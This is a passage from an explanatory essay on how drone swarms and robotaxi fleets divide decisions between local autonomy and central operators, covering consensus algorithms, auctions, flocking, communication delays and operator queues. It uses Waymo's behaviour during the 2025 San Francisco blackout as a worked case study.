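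The model also treats b as known. If the commander knew that drone 5 always dropped its buoys 50 metres too far north, a programmer could subtract 50 metres. The trouble comes from the part of b that nobody has measured. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to Dessein's model and others like it in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, calling the assumption of a known bias unrealistic for AI systems.

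Using an average value for b can give the wrong answer. Suppose drone 5 is off by 10 metres in nine situations out of ten and by 200 metres in the tenth. Its average error is 29 metres, which is better than the commander's 36. But the model penalises large errors heavily, and by that measure the drone's typical error is 64 metres, so the commander should decide. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) assumes that the superior can't even say how likely each situation is, so it judges each delegation rule by its worst expected loss. Stricter rules give the agent less room to act against the superior's interests, but they also block useful adaptation.

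Herrmann and colleagues show that trusting an agent with every kind of problem requires nearly perfect agreement on values. Delegating one kind of problem can make sense even when the agent and its superior disagree considerably, if the agent is more accurate or has options the superior lacks. Tests of how well drone 5 places buoys are therefore a reason to let it place buoys, but they provide little evidence about whether it should decide when to abandon a lane.

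### Sharing everything among the drones

One remedy for scattered information is for the drones to share everything. If each sent its video separately to the other seven, the 56 streams would need 224 Mbit/s. Broadcasting each stream once to all the others would reduce this to 32 Mbit/s, which is still too much for a 10 Mbit/s channel. Text reports fit easily at this scale, but separate messages add up quickly as the group grows. Eighty drones each sending a text report to every other drone once a second would need 12.6 Mbit/s, compared with 0.16 Mbit/s if they broadcast the reports.

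Sharing data can also make the drones dependent on one another. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, a US Air Force engineer, warns that designers who assume more information is always better may end up with aircraft that can't function without constant updates. A pilot who loses GPS can follow a coastline, and can avoid the aircraft in front without being told to. Enloe wants drones to have similar basic abilities on board and still share data when they can. The essay offers no test results, but the reasoning is sound. A few lost messages are dangerous if drone 5 needs drone 2's position every second to avoid a collision, but if it can detect drone 2 with its own sensors, the same loss mostly makes the search less efficient.

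Mistakes spread as well. If drone 2 misidentifies a plastic bag as a lifejacket, all eight drones may turn towards it. If the others pass the report on without recording its source, a single sighting can look like several.

Sharing among the drones also doesn't give the operator the video that never left them. It would use less bandwidth to have each drone keep its recordings for a set time and let the operator request footage of a particular place. Ten seconds of video from one camera would take four seconds to send over an otherwise idle link. The operator could then look at the dark shape from ten past nine, if drone 5 still had the recording and the operator had some reason to request footage of that stretch of water.

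## How a group of platforms reaches a decision

Even drones that share information well need a way to turn it into one set of actions, so that drone 3 circles the pale shape while the other seven keep searching. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, lists four ways, from the most centralised to the least. A central planner can give every drone its task. Leaders can each direct a small squad under a higher-level controller. The drones can decide among themselves by voting or holding an auction. Or they can react to one another, as birds in a flock do, without any explicit agreement.

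| Arrangement | Who holds the information | Which messages flow | If one member drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | The station holds every report, and each drone holds its own orders | Reports in, orders out | The planner reassigns the drone's work, but if the planner fails, nobody issues new orders |
| Hierarchy | Each leader holds its squad's details, and the station holds summaries | Between members and leader, and between leader and station | A leader can cover for a member, but losing a leader cuts off its squad |
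| Vote or auction | Each drone holds its own readings and what its neighbours have sent | Estimates, votes or bids between drones | The rest carry on if messages can still reach them all |
| Emergent coordination | Each drone has only what it senses nearby | None, or short position broadcasts | Neighbours react to the gap, but nothing reports it |

### Planners and squad leaders

In the coast search, a central planner would work in a cycle. Each drone sends the station its position, battery level and contacts. The planning program estimates how useful each drone would be in each lane, picks the best combination and sends out the orders. There are 40,320 ways to match eight drones with eight lanes, but standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best one without trying them all. If drone 5 crashes, the program plans again for the remaining seven.

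Scharre says that central planning needs more bandwidth than the alternatives, but this depends on what the planner has to receive. Short text reports use very little of the coast link's capacity. Sometimes computation limits the planner instead of bandwidth. Assigning lanes is easy, but Zhou and Hunt (2026) point out in *Facultative Swarming* that finding collision-free paths for hundreds of warehouse robots can overwhelm a central planner when something disrupts part of the building.

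A hierarchy divides this work. Suppose drones 1 and 5 each lead three others. The station gives each leader half the coast, and the leader splits its half into lanes. The station then deals with two drones instead of eight, although its orders take an extra step to reach the other six. The levels can work in different ways. Scharre describes strategy-game software in which separate programs directed individual squads, moved several squads at once and chose the overall strategy. A person could make the decisions at the top level, and the drones in each squad could hold auctions.

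If drone 5 crashes, its squad needs a new leader. Olfati-Saber and Murray, in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, treat choosing a leader as a "max-consensus" problem, in which the group must agree on the highest value any member holds. Suppose drones 6, 7 and 8 have 70%, 40% and 55% of their battery left, and only drone 7 is in range of both the others. Each drone repeatedly broadcasts the highest figure it has so far and the number of the drone that figure belongs to. After one round drone 7 has the 70% figure, and after two, drone 8 does too, so all three follow drone 6.

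This procedure never lowers a stored value. If drone 6 then crashes, the other two still have its 70% in memory and keep following it as their leader. The drones therefore also need a regular signal that the leader is still flying, and a rule for restarting the procedure when the signal stops.

### Agreement by averaging

Drones may also need to agree on a quantity, such as how fast wreckage is drifting. In averaging consensus, each one repeatedly moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours, meaning the drones it can exchange messages with. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give the update formula. With every link weighted equally, it is:

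x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + ε × Σ [x_j(k) − x_i(k)]

Here x_i(k) is drone i's estimate after k rounds, and the sum runs over its neighbours j. The step size ε sets how far each drone moves its estimate in a round, and it must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has.

Suppose drones 1, 2 and 3 estimate the drift at 10, 20 and 60 metres a minute. Drone 2 can communicate with both the others, but they can't communicate with each other. The largest number of neighbours is two, so ε must be below 0.5, and the designer picks 0.25. In the first round drone 2's estimate changes to 20 + 0.25 × (−10 + 40) = 27.5 metres a minute.

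| Round | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 29.4 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 29.8 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 28.6 | 30.0 | 31.4 |

All three drones' values approach 30, the average of the starting values, although drones 1 and 3 never exchange a message. The average stays the same throughout because when one drone raises its value in response to a neighbour, the neighbour lowers its own by the same amount.

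Setting the step size ε exactly at the limit can prevent the drones from agreeing. If there were only two drones and ε were 1, each would adopt the other's estimate in every round, and they would swap values forever. Olfati-Saber and colleagues call setting ε at the limit a common mistake.

How quickly the group agrees depends on which members can exchange messages. In the example, each round eventually removes a quarter of the remaining disagreement. If drones 1 and 3 could also exchange messages, each round would remove three quarters. In large networks, a few long-distance links make agreement much faster. Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that in a network of 1,000 members, each linked only to its ten nearest neighbours, randomly rewiring the links can raise the standard measure of agreement speed more than 1,500 times.

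Losing a member can change the value the group settles on. If drone 3 crashes after the first round, the other two hold 12.5 and 27.5 and settle on 20. They would have settled on 15 if drone 3 had never taken part, so its estimate still affects the result after it crashes. If drone 2 crashes instead, drones 1 and 3 have no way to exchange estimates and can't agree.

A faulty member can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose drone 3's software sticks at 60. The others keep moving towards it, reaching about 57 and 58 after 30 rounds, and eventually the whole group settles on 60. If two drones stick at different values, the group never agrees. An attacker who controls one drone can therefore pull all the others to a chosen value, unless their software detects and ignores the compromised drone. Scharre's claim that an attacker can hijack only some members of a swarm with no central controller,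 not the whole swarm, is therefore too optimistic for a group that uses plain averaging.

Averaging also doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pale shape is a hull, but the drones can vote or copy the majority of their neighbours. Kelly (2025), in *Self-organised Communication-aware Control Structures for Robot Swarms*, simulated swarms that had to decide which of two colours covered more of the ground, with some areas blocking all communication. The swarms decided faster when they also coordinated according to where messages could get through.

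### An auction for three tasks

Dividing up work is harder than agreeing on a number, because the drones have to do different things. Suppose drones A, B and C must each take one of three tasks. Task 1 is to check the pale shape, task 2 is to check some debris, and task 3 is to finish a lane. The table shows how much each drone would contribute to each task, allowing for its position and battery.

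| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Drone B | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Drone C | 4 | 3 | 2 |

In a simple auction, each drone bids its value for a task and the highest bidder wins it. Some versions need an auctioneer. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022) describes a version in which a robot acts as auctioneer for each new task and then monitors the work, which gives some protection if the winner breaks down.

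Taking the best remaining bid each time gives task 1 to drone A for 9. Drones B and C match each other on each remaining task, so either can take either one, and the total is 9 + 3 + 2 = 14. A planner that compares all six possible assignments gives task 2 to drone A, task 1 to drone B and task 3 to drone C, for a higher total of 8 + 8 + 2 = 18. Sending drone A to the debris lowers its score by only one point and frees task 1 for drone B, which scores much lower on the other tasks.

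Bertsekas's *Auction Algorithms* describes a different kind of auction that also finds the 18. Each task has a price, which starts here at zero. A drone without a task takes the one with the highest value minus price, even if another drone holds it. It then raises that task's price by the gap in value minus price between its best and second-best options, plus a small fixed amount, 0.25 in this run.

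| Bid | Drone | Value minus price for tasks 1, 2 and 3 | Takes | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9, 8, 1 | Task 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | B | 6.75, 3, 2 | Task 1, from A | 5.25 |
| 3 | A | 3.75, 8, 1 | Task 2 | 4.50 |
| 4 | C | −1.25, −1.50, 2 | Task 3 | 3.50 |

After four bids every drone has a task, and the total is 18. Drone A did not need to see drone B's values, because the higher price of task 1 was enough to make it choose task 2. The small fixed amount prevents endless bidding between drones that find two tasks equally attractive. Bertsekas proves that the final total falls short of the best one by at most that amount times the number of drones. Here that limit is 0.75, and since all the values are whole numbers, 18 must be the best possible total. A smaller fixed amount gives a tighter guarantee but tends to need more bids.

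The drop from 18 to 14 therefore comes from giving each task to the highest bidder, which an auction doesn't have to do. But many swarm algorithms use simple bids, partly because they have to work with patchy communications and drones that each take on several tasks.

### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

The best-known example comes from Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Their consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) needs no auctioneer. It repeats four steps:

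1. **Build a list.** Each drone picks the task to which it can add most value, then the next, working out where each would fit best in its route. It bids only if it can beat the highest bid it has received for that task.
2. **Exchange bids.** The drone sends its neighbours the highest bid it has on record for each task, with the name of the bidder.
3. **Settle conflicts.** A higher bid replaces a lower one. Equal bids need a fixed rule, and in the versions tested in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) the robot with the lowest number wins.
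4. **Let go.** A drone that loses a task drops it, along with every task it added to its list afterwards. It then goes back to the first step, and the process ends when no bids change.

The fourth step is needed because a drone's bid for a task depends on the tasks listed before it. Suppose drone 5 has listed the pale shape first and the debris second. Its bid for the debris allowed for the time it would spend on the shape. If drone 3 wins the shape, drone 5 could reach the debris sooner, so its old bid is wrong and it has to work out a new one.

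With a limit of one task each, the three drones in the example all start by bidding for task 1. Drone A wins with 9. Drones B and C then both bid 3 for task 2, the tie goes to drone B, and drone C takes task 3. The result is 14 again.

Choi and colleagues prove that the algorithm ends with no two drones holding the same task, and that the result is worth at least a known fraction of the best possible one. The proof assumes that a drone never bids more for a task because of other tasks already on its list. Two shapes floating side by side could break this condition, since a drone that flies out to one can check the other with little extra flying. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* mentions later work that modified the algorithm to improve its convergence.

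Alternatively, every drone can do the central planner's job. If drones A, B and C each receive the whole table of values and run the same program, all three find the assignment worth 18, and each carries out its own part. This can fail if their tables differ. Suppose drone A has missed an update and still lists drone B's values as 3, 4 and 2. Its program then finds a best total of 15, with drone A on task 1. Drone B, using the correct table, also goes to task 1, so no drone checks the debris.

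Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, tested six allocation methods in simulation, mainly with four robots and ten targets on a 19-by-19 grid. In tests where the robots had to agree on an allocation before moving, a version of CBBA for irregular communications became unreliable as more messages were lost. A method in which each robot solves the whole assignment problem on board stayed stable in every condition tested, so mismatched tables do not necessarily cause failure. This method also sent the fewest messages, but if a message reporting a finished target was lost, another robot could revisit that target.

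These conditions were easier than those of a real search. The robots had the locations of all the targets from the start, and the simulator never dropped the messages they used to avoid collisions.

### Flocking

In emergent coordination, no drone holds a plan and none of them negotiate. The classic example comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted an alternative to scripting the path of every bird in a flock, so he gave each simulated bird rules for responding to the others. *Boids*, a short explanation of the method, describes three rules, which apply only to nearby neighbours:

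- **Separation:** steer away from any neighbour that is too close.
- **Alignment:** adjust your velocity towards the average velocity of your neighbours.
- **Cohesion:** move towards the average position of your neighbours.

Many times a second, the software turns each rule into an arrow with a direction and a length. It then adds them together:

steering = w1 × separation + w2 × alignment + w3 × cohesion

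The weights w1, w2 and w3 set how strongly each rule counts. Suppose drone 5 is flying north, with drone 4 60 metres to its west and drone 6 20 metres to its east. The average position of its neighbours is 20 metres to the west, so cohesion pulls it west. If the minimum distance is 30 metres, separation also pushes it west, away from drone 6. But if both neighbours have begun to turn north-east, alignment pulls it east, and the weights determine which way it goes.

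A flock would be bad at searching the coast, because all eight cameras would film much the same water. For a search, the designer would want strong separation and little or no cohesion, so that the drones spread out. The drones could also avoid water that another drone has already marked, for example with dye. Scharre notes that termites also coordinate by changing their surroundings, and that jamming radio messages doesn't affect this method. He suggests that an operator could influence a swarm by placing simulated scent marks that attract or repel its members.

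Flocking handles losses well because the neighbours of a crashed drone respond to whichever drones are left. But they may not cover the water it was searching, and no drone is assigned to report the loss to the operator. Alignment is a form of averaging consensus applied to velocity, with a changing set of neighbours, so it has similar weaknesses. A drone stuck on one heading can pull others along with it, and if the flock splits in two, the two groups can fly off in different directions. Even when every drone works properly, the group's path can be hard to predict from the rules.

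### Training together and acting apart

People wrote all the rules described so far. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the software for several drones learns its own rules through trial and error, usually in simulation, guided by a reward for good results. Researchers often describe the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, each drone receives only its own observations, but the drones share one reward and the result depends on what all of them do. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions the model for missions with several cooperating drones.

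A shared reward makes it hard to tell which actions helped. If the drones find the boat after 40 minutes, the reward doesn't show whether drone 5's turn in the twelfth minute made any difference. Central training with distributed execution tackles this by using information in training that the drones won't have in flight. One common version works as follows:

1. A simulator places a boat and eight drones on an artificial coast. Each drone's software, called its policy, chooses an action from that drone's own observations.
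2. A separate program, the critic, receives everything, including the position of the boat and all eight actions. It estimates how much reward the group will go on to earn, and improves by comparing its estimates with what happens.
3. The training program asks the critic what the estimate would have been if drone 5 had acted differently and the other seven had not. If drone 5's actual action looks better than the alternatives, the program makes that action more likely in similar situations.
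4. After a great many simulated searches, the engineers install the policies on the real drones and leave the critic behind.

The engineers exercised central influence over the group before it flew, when they chose what to reward in training, what the simulated coast looked like and which faults the drones encountered there. In flight the group may still look completely distributed, with no planner and perhaps no messages.

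In the three-task example, training might teach drone A to leave the most valuable task to others whenever its second choice is worth nearly as much. Drone A would then go to task 2 without any message from drone B, even on days when no other drone was close enough to take task 1. Like this learned policy, the 24-minute limit adapted from Arrow's example works well only on average, but an engineer can read the limit, while a learned policy may be spread over millions of numbers.

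How the other drones respond when one crashes depends on their training. If the simulator sometimes removed a drone at random, the others may have learned to cover the gap. If all eight survived every simulated search, their reaction to a loss depends largely on luck. The commander can't retrain the drones during a search, and can influence them only through commands that the training included, such as a change of search area.

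### Mixed and changing arrangements

Groups can combine these methods, and some can change their arrangement during a mission. Zhou and Hunt describe one example, the "self-organising nervous system", in which robots elect some of their number as temporary "brains" that supervise the sensing and decisions of the others. According to Kelly, its developers applied it to groups of ground robots and drones, with a drone as the brain.

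Kelly also simulated swarms of 25, 100 and 500 members that formed and dissolved their own hierarchies. The tests measured how long events in the area waited for attention and how many messages reached the human operator. More centralisation did not guarantee better performance.

Another mixture lets a person take part in the drones' auction. Guillet, Grand and Lesire changed CBBA so that one member, human or machine, can bid on behalf of another. In the three-task example, an operator who can see the whole table could enter a bid of 10 for drone B on task 1. That beats drone A's 9, so drone A takes task 2, drone C takes task 3, and the group reaches the total of 18. An operator can leave the allocation to the drones by entering no bids, or control all of it by bidding for everything. So far the method has worked in simulated task allocation.

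Software can also choose the arrangement. *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a large language model to recommend centralised, hierarchical or "holonic" control. Under holonic control, drones form and re-form teams among themselves. The recommendation is based on the task, the size of the swarm, the quality of communications and the risk of failures. The model recommends centralised control for a small search and rescue group with good communications, and holonic control for a large group with poor communications.

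The test simulated battery use, so it provides little evidence of how well a language model makes this choice. The simulation assumed that each drone in a centralised swarm of N drones uses 10 + 5N units of energy in every round, compared with 10 + 3√N in a hierarchy and 11 in a holonic swarm. Hierarchies could form only with at least 14 drones, and holonic swarms only with at least 42. The adaptive swarm grew to 126 drones, while the centralised one never exceeded 20. But the formulas already assume that central control uses a lot of energy in large groups, and a fixed rule that switched at 14 and 42 drones could do the same job. Sadik and colleagues don't name the language model, and they say the system still needs field trials.

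Zhou and Hunt's October 2026 proposal gives more attention to the switch between central and local control. They treat swarming as a mode that a group can enter and leave. A central planner runs the group in good conditions, and the robots coordinate locally when central control becomes too burdensome or dangerous. The drawbacks of central control include penalties for a crowded link or the risk that an enemy will detect radio signals. The drawbacks of local control include poorer plans and the later work of combining the robots' information again.

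To avoid constant switching, the group changes mode only when the other mode's penalty is lower by more than a set margin. Suppose local control has a penalty of 14 points and the margin is 2. The group leaves central control when central control's penalty rises above 16, and returns only when it falls below 12. Between those values, the group stays in its current mode.

Zhou and Hunt say that the planner always orders the switch to local control, but that the robots may have to make the decision to return to central control if they can't reach the planner or no longer trust it. The first claim doesn't seem right when contact is lost suddenly. If a drone flies behind a headland and loses contact, the planner can't tell it to change mode, so the drone has to detect the loss and switch by itself.

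The idea was tested only on an overloaded planner, in a simulation without moving robots. As the workload grew, the controller stepped down from an optimal planner to a faster approximate one, and then to local rules. It stepped back up when the load eased, and it did not switch rapidly back and forth between modes. Jamming, lost links and compromised planners remain untested.

The riskiest time may be during the switch, when some robots have changed mode and others haven't. Zhou and Hunt call this a "window of vulnerability" and don't yet know how to limit it. In the coast search, drone 3 might still be waiting for the station to assign the pale shape while drones 4 and 5 are already bidding for it. The station might then send drone 3 to the shape just as drone 5 wins the auction for it.

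## What local decisions gain in speed

Drones that decide among themselves do not have to wait for the station. The wait for a remote decision consists of the time messages spend on the link, the time the operator takes to respond, and the time a question spends queued behind other drones' questions. The link delay is often the shortest of the three, though it gets the most attention.

### A time budget for one decision

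Suppose drone 5's camera detects a ship's mast ahead while the operator is already watching its video. The table compares a decision made on shore with one made on the drone.

| Step | Operator decides | Drone decides |
|---|---|---|
| Picture travels to the station | 0.6 s | none |
| Person or software responds | 3 s | 0.1 s |
| Order travels back | 0.6 s | none |
| Total | 4.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Distance flown at 20 metres a second | 84 m | 2 m |

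Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes the drone another 40 metres, so it needs 124 metres in total to stop if the operator decides and 42 metres if it decides by itself. If the camera can pick out a mast at 100 metres, the drone can stop in time only if it makes the decision itself.

A perfect link would save only 24 of the 84 metres, because the operator accounts for most of the delay. Slowing down would help more. At just under 17 metres a second, the drone could wait for the operator and still stop within 100 metres, although it would search less water. The delay hardly matters for the pale shape, because the drone loses only a few seconds when it overshoots by 84 metres and turns round.

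Robotaxi companies face a trade-off between vehicle speed and communication delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies, gives average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly, but only at 10 miles an hour or less.

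Delays on satellite links have led the US Air Force to keep some decisions near the aircraft. Crews in the United States fly large Predator and Reaper drones over other continents by satellite. A signal travels about 72,000 kilometres up to a geostationary satellite and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The picture from the drone and the pilot's correction each make this trip, so the total delay is at least 0.48 seconds, and processing and ground networks can push it above a second.

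A control delay of more than a second is tolerable when an aircraft is circling at altitude. During a landing at 50 metres a second, however, the aircraft would travel more than 50 metres before the pilot saw the effect of a correction, and a pilot who sees no effect tends to correct again. A second crew near the runway therefore handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and hands the aircraft over for the rest of the mission.

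This arrangement moved the decision closer to the aircraft but left it with a person. The US Army instead gave the similar Gray Eagle automatic takeoff and landing, which the Air Force later added to the Reaper.

### The data-rate theorem

Some decisions can't wait because the situation gets worse by itself. A small multi-rotor drone tips over unless something keeps correcting its tilt. Control engineers have worked out how much information a remote controller needs to keep such a system steady.

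Suppose drone 5 had no autopilot and the station had to keep it level. Any error in the station's estimate of the tilt would double every tenth of a second, so an estimate accurate to within one degree would be accurate only to within two degrees a tenth of a second later. The drone could send one bit to indicate which half of that range contains the true tilt, bringing the uncertainty back to one degree. But gusts keep adding a little uncertainty, so one bit every tenth of a second is not quite enough.

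Tatikonda and Mitter (2004), in *Control Under Communication Constraints*, and Nair and Evans (2004), in *Stabilizability of Stochastic Linear Systems with Finite Feedback Data Rates*, proved general versions of this result, known as the data-rate theorem. For a linear system, the controller needs

R > Σ log₂|λ_i|

Here R is the number of bits per time step, and the sum covers only the unstable motions, each of which grows by a factor λ_i per step. If R is below this sum, no controller can keep the system steady.

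Drone 5 can tip sideways or forwards, and both errors double each step, so the minimum is 2 bits per step, or 20 bits a second. All eight drones would need just over 160 bits a second, less than 0.002% of the coast link's capacity. The theorem is therefore a reason to put the autopilot on the drone only if the link's capacity is extremely low, as it might be on an underwater acoustic channel shared by many vehicles.

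Delay is a much better reason to make decisions locally. During the 1.2-second round trip, an error doubles twelve times and becomes 4,096 times larger, so a hundredth of a degree grows to 41 degrees. A real drone would have crashed by then, although in the ideal mathematics a fixed delay doesn't raise the minimum data rate, because the controller can predict ahead and the error stays finite.

Lost messages also matter, even if every message that arrives is perfectly detailed. If each message has an independent chance of being lost, the average squared error stays bounded only when that chance is below 1/λ², here 25%.

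### The operator as a queue

Most decisions in the coast search are less urgent than keeping a drone level, and the operator could make any one of them in time. But the operator falls behind when several drones need decisions at once.

Suppose each drone searches for two minutes on average and then asks about a shape. The operator needs 20 seconds to look at the picture and answer, much longer than the 3 seconds for an obvious mast. The offered load is the amount of work arriving per unit of the operator's time:

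8 drones × 20 seconds ÷ 120 seconds = 1.33

A load above 1 means work arrives faster than one person can do it. The backlog still has a limit, unlike in an ordinary queue, because a waiting drone circles and sends no new requests. The operator stays busy while part of the fleet sits idle.

Fan-out is the number of platforms one person can serve. A common estimate divides the length of a drone's cycle by the part that needs the operator, which here gives 140 seconds divided by 20, or seven drones. This assumes that no two drones need the operator at the same time. In the next table, the gaps between questions and the length of the answers vary at random around the same averages, following the standard exponential model.

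| Drones | Searching, on average | Waiting or getting an answer | Average time from question to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 31 s |
| 8 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 62 s |
| 16 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 200 s |

Doubling the fleet from eight to sixteen adds less than one working drone. One operator can keep no more than six drones searching, however large the fleet, because each answer takes 20 seconds to give and lets one drone search for two minutes.

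Letting the drones decide easy cases themselves would help much more than buying extra drones. If each drone requested a decision every four minutes instead of every two, 6.9 of the eight would be searching on average. These figures are optimistic because they assume an operator who never tires or loses track of which drone is making a request.

They also depend on the drones sending requests independently. If fog causes all eight to request help at once, the last one waits 160 seconds for its answer. An operator who copes easily on a normal day can therefore fall behind when the drones most need help.

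### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. When they ask, they are operating at level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation and do not move until they get an answer.

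Most crossings went well. Waymo's first account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the blackout also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed the replies.

Waymo (2026) reported in its filing to the state regulator that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

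Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, which is a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says the count also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so dividing it by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

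The delay on the link accounts for very little of a two-minute stop. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, so even the slower round trip takes about half a second.

According to the same post, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, which can work well if the cars rarely request help. If each answer took 30 seconds, the 70 assistants could handle 140 requests a minute. If a blackout led 300 cars to request help every two minutes, they would send 150 requests a minute, and a backlog would grow even if the other 2,700 cars sent none. Waymo has not said how many requests came in that evening, and at a city hearing in March its representatives declined to give the ratio of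 remote operators to cars.

Stalled cars can also make the queue of requests worse. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, the order in which staff answer requests matters, because freeing one car may do nothing until another has moved. Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue could have caused spiralling delays, beyond those from a staff shortage alone. In its account, Waymo confirms the backlog but doesn't say how it ranked the requests.

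The consequences reached people who had nothing to do with the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline, so the surge that left the road blocked also made it harder to reach the people who might have cleared it.

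The city's records also complicate Waymo's timeline, because firefighters arriving at the substation at about 2:20 pm found a Waymo blocking traffic, well before the 5 pm surge. The records don't show whether that car was waiting for an answer.

### Parking the fleet and changing the rules

The order to park the fleet was a central decision, and it worked, though not immediately. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the road, and said that the company complied, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). But the city received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Some may have concerned cars that had been stuck for a while, since a car trapped in a jam can't move to a parking place. Service resumed in most places the next day.

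Sending one order to hundreds of cars avoids the queue because nobody has to examine each intersection. But the order needs a working link, and if the blackout had also cut the cars' connections, neither the answers nor the order would have arrived.

Waymo then let its cars decide more by themselves. It had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. It now marks a region as blacked out so that the cars can cross dark signals with fewer requests, though they still rely on the centre for that information. An internal alert also warns staff when requests suddenly increase.

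Later official documents add little about the cause. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) repeats the number of stops and the 53-minute call, and attributes the stoppages to the failed signals. The official response has mostly been new rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an official message. The 30-second rule effectively limits the wait for emergency workers, but it doesn't cover requests from the cars themselves.

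The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state that August, after staff had asked how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. More gridlock had already occurred during the Fourth of July fireworks, and giving cars information about a power cut does not necessarily prepare them for a crowd of 100,000. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor wrote to the state that the manual overrides for public safety workers had reportedly not worked as designed.

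The other remedy is to hire more assistants. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would have shortened the queue, but a company that relied on them alone would need enough people for its worst evening, and most would have little to do on other days.

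### Fast and wrong

A quick decision is useful only if it is usually right, and a drone can complete a mistaken action before anyone can stop it. Suppose drone 5 wrongly decides to descend 25 metres into the path of a helicopter. At 5 metres a second, the descent takes 5 seconds. The operator needs 4.2 seconds to receive the report, react and send an order to stop, which leaves 0.8 seconds. If the drone descends twice as fast, the order arrives too late.

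A car that asks for help only when it is unsure sends no request when it is confidently wrong. Waymo's assistants do not continuously watch the cars, so the operator may have no chance to intervene. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. The cars seem to have asked for help too rarely in these incidents, after asking too often during the blackout. None of the incidents caused a collision or an injury, but California banned the cars from its freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

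The fault was known by June, when NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo systems that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. In November, Waymo again resorted to a central decision and took its whole fleet off freeways.

A second recall that month concerned intersections where police or city workers direct traffic by hand. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, doesn't connect this fault with the blackout update. But officers sometimes direct traffic during power cuts, so a car that crosses dark intersections more readily also has to understand hand signals.

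Stopping and waiting isn't always safe either, as the blocked ambulance shows, but moving off again can also be a mistake. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's former rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then moved off again, dragging the person 20 feet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses but set off again while the buses' warning lights were still flashing or their stop arms were out.

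A vehicle that asks a person for help may still get a wrong answer. Senator Markey's report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had said their software would ignore dangerous advice.

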